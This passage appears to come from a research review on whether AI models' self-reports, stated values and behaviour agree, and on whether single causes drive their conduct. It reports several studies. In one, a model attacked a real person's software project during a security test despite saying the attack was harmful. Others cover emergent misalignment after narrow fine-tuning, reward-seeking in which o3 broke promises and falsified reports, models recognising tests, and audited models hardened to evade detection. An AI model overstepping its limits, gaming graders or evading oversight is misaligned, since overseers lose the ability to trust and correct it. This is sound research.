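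### Questionnaires and behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 language models two questionnaires written for people, one on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and extraversion, and one on self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, a model was told that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Another tested whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers ran each test 27 times, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the randomness of the model's answers.

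Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

This is less like Hinde's test than it seems. Describing oneself as outgoing and turning over cards measure different things, even though extraverted people tend to take more risks. A model could have stable tendencies that go together differently than they do in people. The analysis also looked for links within each model, across its runs, and these models' answers to the questionnaires were fairly steady, so a link could have been hard to detect. Similarly, in a study of rats that had all fasted for 24 hours, hunger might hardly predict how much they ate.

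A second experiment put a personality description in the prompt. Models described as agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to the user's opinion about as often as before, or only slightly more. Describing a model as self-controlled raised its self-control score without reliably changing how many cards it turned over. The questionnaire scores may have risen simply because the models repeated the descriptions they had just read.

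### Could it be noise, or the wrong questions?

Human personality traits may be a poor way to describe language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models' answers to personality questionnaires don't group together as people's do, and that measures designed for models look more promising.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and Contreras used factor analysis to identify five tendencies behind the answers. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies from the models to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same tendencies, and three language models rated all 2,500.

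| Tendency | Correlation of self-reports with people's ratings | Correlation of people's ratings with models' ratings | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 |

The reliability column shows how well one half of the human ratings predicts the other half. Noise in the ratings limits their correlation with another measure to roughly the square root of their reliability. For guardedness this limit is √.62, or about .79, so noise can't explain the correlation of −.14. People and models largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match those judgments. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it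 as slightly more guarded.

Verbosity did better, with a correlation of .40. That is about 71 percent of the highest value possible, but with only 25 models, even this could be chance. The models' self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words they wrote (.12).

Different forms of self-report can also disagree with each other. Contreras asked models about the same tendencies in direct questions and in short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds of question were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

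Language models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated .53 with ratings by other language models, but only .18 with ratings by people. Similarly, rats' hunger and thirst scores in Anderson's study agreed mostly because both came from the activity wheel. Language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = .04), and Contreras regards it as suggestive. Still, a developer who checked the self-reports only against other models' ratings could have concluded that the self-reports were accurate.

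### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

Questionnaires cover what a model generally does, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, compared a model's answers with its behavior in the same situation. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

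Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real and not part of the test. In some runs the model then continued with its task, and in others the researchers asked it whether an attack would cause harm and break the rules of the test.

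As the evidence increased, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most runs but not all.

The model's answers are therefore a poor guide to its actions in this situation. But this mismatch doesn't prove that the model has two separate values, because only one of the two measures changed. A single reluctance to harm people might be strong enough to change an answer but too weak to make the model abandon a task.

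The model may also have believed different things while working and when questioned. While working, it often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. If it really believed the target was simulated while working but not when questioned, the disagreement would be about the facts, not about how bad it is to harm someone. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's bad arguments "motivated reasoning" because they always favored continuing with the task.

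How well the models' answers matched their actions also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had answered that attacking would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

Some models also recognize tests, which makes agreement between answers and actions harder to interpret. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. But they were also much more likely to recognize that the researchers were testing whether they would behave as intended, so they might behave differently when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2 percent of its runs, but when asked afterward, it identified the scenario's purpose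 45 percent of the time.

### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

Economists have long compared people's stated preferences, which they report when asked, with their revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

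In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, when asked directly and when making choices. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, for many pairs, and built a stated ranking from the answers. They built a revealed ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to lie to save a sick child. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

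When Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation was about .2. It rose to about .7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions and the researchers excluded those answers. But when models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas too, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below.

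None of these results alone establishes the size of the gap between models' stated values and their behavior. The increase to .7 makes sense if forced choices add noise. If a model has no preference between privacy and creativity but must name one, its answer may depend on the wording, and a few dozen such answers can scramble a ranking. The later drop is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because many models gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that few choices were left for ranking their values. A model that answers "it depends" may have no fixed ranking of values.

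A similar problem affects surveys that compare models' values with those of different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the format of the questions could change the results considerably. They also found that a model that agreed with a culture on a few issues often did not agree with it on others, so a survey that covers only a few issues could mislead researchers.

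Not every change in wording has a large effect. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, then repeated them with a note listing the values each action served. Larger models, and models with more training to behave as developers intend, were usually more likely to make the same decision both times.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. If the ranking guided the model's choices, this reminder should not have moved those choices further from the ranking. But it did in many models, including every Claude model they tested.

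### Thousands of answers to one question

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, since some models favor whichever option comes first.

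They then looked for a utility function that would predict these choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ, but its utility varies from one answer to the next with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 2, a plant 1 and a pen 0, all with a variance of .5. The model should choose the parrot over the plant 84 percent of the time, the plant over the pen 84 percent of the time, and the parrot over the pen 98 percent of the time. If it actually chose the pen over the parrot half the time, no utilities would fit all three results.

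The fitted utilities predicted the choices better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, as when a model prefers a parrot to a plant, the plant to a pen, and the pen to the parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

This shows that large models don't answer such questions at random. Unlike Shah's utility function, which fits any behavior, this one could have failed to fit. But every choice came from the same kind of question, so the result shows that one measure is consistent with itself, not that several measures agree. If a model always chose the outcome with the more cheerful wording, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them very well. Those utilities would measure how cheerful the wording was, and might not predict what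 the model would do as an agent. Miller's operated rats might also have ranked foods consistently by how much of each they ate, without the ranking predicting how hard they would work for each food.

In one test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions instead of having them choose "A" or "B". For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a museum fire and compared its answer with the paintings' utilities. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This agreement between two measures is impressive given how many paintings there were to choose from, but both measures depend on what the model says it would do.

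Another of their results points the other way. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the same model may deny valuing people of one country above those of another if asked outright. The choices may reveal a hidden value, or forcing the model to choose may have created a preference it would not otherwise express. Mahajan's models often gave neutral answers when they could, so the second possibility is worth testing before anyone concludes that GPT-4o would act on such a ranking.

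### How much of an error is random?

One kind of question can also produce different answers each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, as an agent with a wrong goal might, or by doing different things on different attempts. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

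error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ from each other. Suppose an agent's attempts at a test are scored 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If it passes 20 percent of the time, its average is .2, so bias² is .8² = .64 and the variance is .2 × .8 = .16. The total error is their sum, .8, and variance makes up a fifth of it. Hägele and colleagues call this fraction "error-incoherence".

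The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. A larger fraction of the models' errors was random when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger fraction of their errors was random. Larger models' errors were less random on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

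Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a large random fraction of a tiny error is not reassuring. In the programming example, an agent that passes the test 99 percent of the time has a bias² of .0001 and a variance of .0099, so 99 percent of its error is random. But it is much more reliable than the first agent, and could be much better at pursuing a goal.

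The critique also argues that the study ignores agents that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the study, replied that such an agent would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would count as bias. His reply is right if the test gives the agent a reason to pursue that outcome. A science question probably doesn't, so an agent with a hidden goal could answer it as well as any other agent. Hägele and colleagues say that bias might dominate if developers trained capable models on a badly chosen objective.

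Some of the variance may not be random either. Each attempt at a multiple-choice question came with different worked examples in the prompt, and the calculation would count any regular effect of those examples as variance.

### Measures that rise together

Some studies have found that different measures agree. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews a study by Ren and colleagues, who measured how positive or negative an experience seemed to be for a model. They compared the model's self-reports with its choices between pairs of past experiences. Across 42 models, the average correlation was .47, and the measures agreed better in more capable models. This is much higher than Contreras's average of .09 between self-reports and human ratings of behavior, but Ren's measures are more alike, since both rely on the model's judgment of its experience.

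*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared the preferences models stated with the choices they later made while moving around a virtual environment. The two were reliably correlated. The models' answers to a 42-question wellbeing scale were less consistent, and changed when the researchers altered the prompts. Specific preferences may be easier to measure consistently than something as broad as wellbeing.

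Agreement also needs the check that Campbell and Fiske proposed. *Don't Ask* (2026) applied it to eight models by comparing their numerical ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes that read the same four things from their internal activity. If a rating of focus measures focus, it should follow the probe for focus more closely than the other three probes. On average, the ratings did not follow their own probes more closely than the others, and none of the four clearly passed. The ratings of wellbeing and focus also correlated .42 with each other, while the probes for them correlated only −.05 or .16, depending on where in the text the researchers read them. This may be because a model gives high numbers for everything when a conversation is going well. The probes might be wrong as well, but the ratings don't seem to measure four separate things.

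In the experiment closest to those on hungry rats, researchers changed one condition and recorded several measures. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that when the researchers repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, several indicators of frustration rose together and the model became more likely to break rules. Frustration may have caused the rule-breaking, but a model whose honest answers keep failing may also break a rule because that is the next thing to try, whatever its other indicators show. One of the paper's proposed tests could help separate these explanations by checking whether the supposed frustration also predicts what the model does in a different setting, where nobody has rejected its answers.

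## Is there evidence of single causes behind many behaviors of a model?

The best evidence for something like a drive in language models comes from experiments in which models trained to behave badly in one narrow way then behaved badly in other ways too. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

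### From insecure code to robbing banks

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

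*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. The second comparison is more informative because that model still learned to write flawed code. The model in the main experiment may have learned something more general, such as how an assistant behaves when it doesn't care what happens to the user.

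Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers led to broad misalignment whichever subject they used, while training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not.

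Fine-tuning on wrong advice does more than weaken a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7 percent of its answers counted as misaligned, and these were in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

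The model might also have copied its bad character from the examples, since another model had written them under instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a different model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning. It wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher when they were inaccurate. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona."

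The misalignment is also easy to remove. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. If fine-tuning had taught the model each kind of bad answer separately, so few examples would probably not have removed them all.

But the effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, without becoming broadly misaligned. This doesn't rule out a single variable, as a reversal could, because a small rise in general badness might be enough to affect deception but too small to affect the other behaviors. Still, someone who measured only deception could have predicted far more misconduct than there was.

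### Turning a direction up and down

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction in activation space is another list of the same length. One way to find a direction for a behavior is to subtract the model's average activations when the behavior is absent from its average activations when the behavior is present. For example, if a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 3) when it praised the user and (3, 2) when it didn't, the direction for praise would be (2, 1).

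Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the list of activations, w is the direction, and α is the strength of the push. If the activations are (4, 1), steering with an α of 2 changes them to (8, 3), which should make praise more likely. An α of −1 changes them to (2, 0), which should make it less likely.

Steering can reveal causes that probes like those in the grid study can't. When steering changes a model's behavior, the cause must be the change in activations, because the prompt and the rest of the network stay the same. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) mentions a case in which researchers could detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, with probes, but steering along the probe direction did not work well.

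To find directions for misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components, each with its own direction. They selected the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

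The strongest of the ten corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona." Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was also active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever kind of wrong answers the model had been trained on. This resembles the discovery of cells that make a well-fed mouse both eat and work for food.

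Steering has the same weakness as the electrodes that made rats eat, drink or gnaw, because a strong artificial push may produce a behavior by a route the system doesn't normally use. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. Their tests are also more convincing on the fine-tuned models than on the original, because steering the fine-tuned models counteracted something that training had produced.

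It is less clear that there is only one cause, since nine other directions also raised and lowered misalignment. They might all be parts of one process, or different characters that happen to give similar answers. The reversal test could help tell which. If steering along one direction led to more dangerous advice but less talk of seizing power than steering along another, a single level of "toxicity" could not explain both results.

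### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a good candidate for a single tendency, since flattering people and agreeing with them both seem like ways to please them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models simple arithmetic and factual questions along with a user's claim about the answer. If a model gives the right answer to 18 − 12 when asked neutrally, its agreement is sycophantic when a user claims the answer is 5 and genuine when the user claims it is 6. In either case, the model might also call the user brilliant.

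They found a direction for each of the three behaviors by subtracting averages, then compared the directions using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the main model they studied, sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about .99. The cosine fell to about .07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

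Steering confirmed that sycophantic agreement, agreement with true claims, and praise are separate behaviors. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the model toward sycophantic agreement, it agreed with more false claims, but it still agreed with true claims and praised users about as often as before. Steering it toward praise had little effect on either kind of agreement. Two smaller models gave similar results.

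So a developer who stops a model from flattering people may not have made it any more willing to correct them. However, the experiment doesn't rule out an earlier cause that the two behaviors share. Vennemeyer and colleagues built their examples so that praise and agreement varied independently, and they added the praise themselves. In ordinary conversations, a model might detect that the user wants approval, and this might make both praise and agreement more likely. Similarly, hunger causes both eating and bar-pressing, even though an experimenter can change either one alone.

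A broader test is to train a model to have more or less of one tendency and then measure many others. A research group did this for every combination of 24 tendencies and invited people to submit theories that predicted the results. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the best predictions had a rank correlation of only about .3 with the results, when the highest possible score was about .85. Even the worst theories did better than chance, so people can partly guess how the tendencies affect each other. But if a model becomes more sycophantic, a guess about what else has changed could easily be wrong.

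### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning could also give a model a broad tendency to do whatever earns a high score. During training, a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model whose goal is a high score behaves just like one whose goal is to do the task, as with the CoinRun agent's two possible goals.

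Counting how often a model cheats doesn't show whether it is seeking reward. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A game-playing program that earns points by making a boat spin is reward-hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a test and decides against it because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it does what its designers wanted.

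*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. Adams and Dickinson similarly made rats dislike a food without teaching them anything new about the lever. If the model's behavior changes to match the new belief, it must have been guided partly by what the model thought the grader would reward.

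Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. Telling a model this directly might not work, because the model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, so that a model couldn't imitate a described behavior. Marks and colleagues had used a similar method in 2025 to teach models what a grader prefers, and the models then acted accordingly.

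At first, Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and this gave misleading results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that European law favored a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership must favor that style too, and adopted it. They therefore began to teach each model about two parties with opposite preferences. One copy of the model might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. The measure was

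gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate of double quotes in the second

If the first copy uses double quotes 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A copy that served users would do the opposite, making the gap negative.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already favored the grader, but the result also suggests that a small gap is weak evidence.

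They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. Campbell and Fiske recommended this kind of check. If later versions were just better at learning from documents, all the gaps should have grown.

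The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
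|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks very honest in one column and very dishonest in the other. Someone who saw only one of its copies might have inferred a value from behavior that depended almost entirely on what the model believed about the grader. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

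This is the strongest evidence so far of one cause behind several behaviors that arose in ordinary training, since nobody was trying to make o3 care about its grader. But the evidence covers a limited range of situations. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uncertain on the other two. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and say a model might think about graders when programming but not when chatting.

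The effect may not appear in every model, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect may therefore depend on something about o3 or its training.

### Traits that spread together

Behaviors can become more common together during training without sharing a cause inside the model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. Give each reply a score s, which is 1 if the reply shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the reply's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals the covariance of the two:

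ΔT = Cov(ω, s) = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s)

Suppose a model gives ten equally likely replies to questions that come with a hint. Five follow the hint, and four of those are correct. Of the five that ignore it, one is correct. A training step that rewards only correctness makes each correct reply 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The share of replies that follow the hint rises from 0.5 to (4 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.56, although nobody rewarded following hints.

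Soubki and colleagues saw this happen in a small language model that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. They rewarded only correct answers, but each question came with another person's suggestion. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

If flattering answers and long answers both tend to get high scores, training will make both more common. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the model has acquired a drive to please, like an observer who thinks gulls have a drive to protect the brood.

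Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as an explanation of emergent misalignment. That seems incomplete, because a model learning to give bad advice about cars never practices recommending bank robbery. Hitchhiking could explain the result only if the trait that spread were something general in the car advice, such as a malicious manner, that also shapes answers about money, and such a trait would again be a shared cause.

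Varied training may also favor broad tendencies over narrow ones. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, each with a trick that works nowhere else. The model can practice each trick in only 1 percent of its training, but it can practice working out what the grader will reward in all of it. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. In its simulations, reward-seeking could prevail over the narrow tricks even if it was very rare at first, provided there were enough different tasks, and the rarer it was, the more tasks were needed.

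The result holds only if thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average and what it learns that way carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. These assumptions may be false. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably carries over well too. Varied training might therefore produce broad abilities without a broad goal.

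Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the team tested it on several models and training methods. If researchers can measure these pressures in a real training run, they may be able to tell whether a trait spread because it was useful in itself or because it accompanied something else.

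### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can test their methods for finding hidden goals by planting one in a model and seeing whether an investigator discovers it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models that had hidden behaviors written into their system prompts. The investigator had to find these behaviors by interacting with the models.

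At first, Rosu and Wang rewarded the auditor for each investigation separately, either for how alarming its findings were or for whether it identified the planted behavior. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing planted, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. Human investigators can make the same mistake, since any behavior fits some goal and a person who expects to find a hidden goal usually can.

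With these changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as the much larger Opus 4.6. It also did well on harder targets that had acquired their hidden behaviors through fine-tuning. But Rosu and Wang cite another study, AuditBench, in which the auditing systems developers use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

An unplanned goal could be easier to find than the ones in the hardened models, because ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach a model to conceal it. It could also be harder to find, because there is no description written beforehand to check an auditor's answer against, as there is for a planted behavior. For example, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew gradually and was clearer in some tasks than in others. One careful auditor could describe it as a desire for high scores, and another as a habit of asking what the grader wants when writing code. They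 would need to observe o3 in a new situation to find out which description lets them predict more of its behavior.

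## Can an AI agent be described by a state space instead of a goal?

A researcher could describe o3's behavior the way McFarland and Sibly described the dove's, instead of tracing it to one thing inside the model, such as a desire for high scores. The researcher would list the conditions that affect what o3 does next and record what it does under different combinations of them.

### The state of a language-model agent

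A language-model agent's next action depends on the model's weights and on the text in its context, which includes its instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, so only the text changes. Files and stored notes affect the agent's choices only once it has read them, and by then they are part of the text.

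A researcher who saves this text therefore has the agent's whole state, which nobody has ever had for a dove. But no two tasks produce the same text, so to make predictions the researcher has to pick a few of its features as axes. Plausible axes are how strongly the instructions are worded, how long ago they appeared, how much of the task is finished, how much effort an action takes, and how much the situation looks like a test.

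An agent's actions move it through this space, as eating moves the dove. Each command and its result become part of the context, so after an agent skips a step, its context includes a record of skipping it. Models also generate their words partly at random, so each point in the space corresponds to a probability for every action rather than to a single action.

### Lines of equal compliance

Suppose a company tells its coding agent to run a set of tests before each change to a program. A researcher varies how many times the instructions state this rule, as a rough measure of their strength, and how many extra steps the tests take, which is the effort of complying. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of 100 runs in which the agent ran the tests.

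| | 5 extra steps | 10 extra steps | 15 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Rule stated twice | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Rule stated three times | 89% | 80% | 67% |

The three combinations that give 67 percent lie on a line of equal compliance, the counterpart of the dove's isocline. Along this line, stating the rule once more makes up for five more steps. In terms of odds, each extra statement doubles the odds of compliance and every five extra steps halve them:

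odds of compliance = 2^(1 + statements − steps/5)

Nobody has tested three statements with 20 extra steps. The formula gives odds of 2⁰ = 1, a probability of 50 percent. This combination is therefore on the same line as one statement with 10 extra steps and two statements with 15.

Now suppose the researcher tests it and only 20 runs in 100 comply, too few to be chance. These agents had already made 40 changes to the program, while the agents in the table were all making their first. The researcher can repeat the test with agents making their first change. If about 50 percent comply, the map was missing an axis for what the agent has done since it read the rule. If only 20 percent comply again, the earlier work doesn't explain the result, and the lines of equal compliance may bend at high costs, where reminders help less.

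### Twelve factors at once

The closest thing to such a map for real language models is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings where they could do something people would disapprove of, such as not sending an email the user had asked for. Across more than 600,000 runs, the researchers independently varied 12 factors, including whether the system prompt gave the model a goal, whether its goals conflicted with people's, whether anyone would review its actions, and the calendar date.

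Their statistical model adds up the effects of the factors:

log odds of the disapproved action = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a starting level and each c is the effect of one factor. Statements and steps combine in the same way in the invented example, so lines of equal probability are easy to calculate. But the researchers assumed this additive form. They had little choice, because their 12 factors have about 7.4 million combinations and they averaged roughly 2,400 runs per model in each setting. If two factors together have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the formula won't capture the difference.

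Järviniemi and colleagues called six of the factors strategic because they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as whether the disapproved action would achieve anything. The other six, such as irrelevant filler text and instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, explained the models' behavior about as well. But the most influential of these non-strategic factors were instructions, and an agent whose goal was to do as it was told would also respond to those, so their influence could partly reflect a goal.

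Disapproved actions were also so rare at first that the researchers had to adjust the settings until some appeared. Such adjustments can create a false axis. Suppose someone starts with a setting in which nobody reviews the model's actions, and rewords it until the model misbehaves. They then add a reviewer and see less misbehavior. But almost any change might have reduced it, because the wording was chosen to produce misbehavior without a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by trying their adjustments on random combinations of factors.

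### Cheese or the corner

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mapped the behavior of a much simpler agent, a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top-right corner during training. When it was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others. The network had no memory, so its state was the current picture of the maze.

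The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, and tried to predict from the layout whether the network would reach the cheese. If they always guessed that it would, they were right 71.4 percent of the time. Using three distances raised this to 82.4 percent, which removed more than a third of the errors. The network was less likely to reach the cheese the farther the cheese was from the corner, and the farther it was from the fork, both in steps and in a straight line.

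The apparent influence of straight-line distance is surprising. The network can't walk through walls, so if it had learned to maximize its reward, its choices should depend on the number of steps. But the evidence for this axis is modest, because the two distances from the fork are highly correlated and leaving out the straight-line one lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

The team's earlier forum report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, included a fourth distance, from the fork to the corner. Its effect had the opposite sign from what they expected, and they could not explain why. Mini and colleagues later found that this distance predicted nothing on its own and left it out. A regression assigns a coefficient to every proposed axis, including those that don't belong in the state space.

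Thinking in terms of goals had also misled the team. They had expected the network to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, so when it went to neither in some mazes, they dismissed those mazes as exceptions. They later concluded that it had a richer set of goals.

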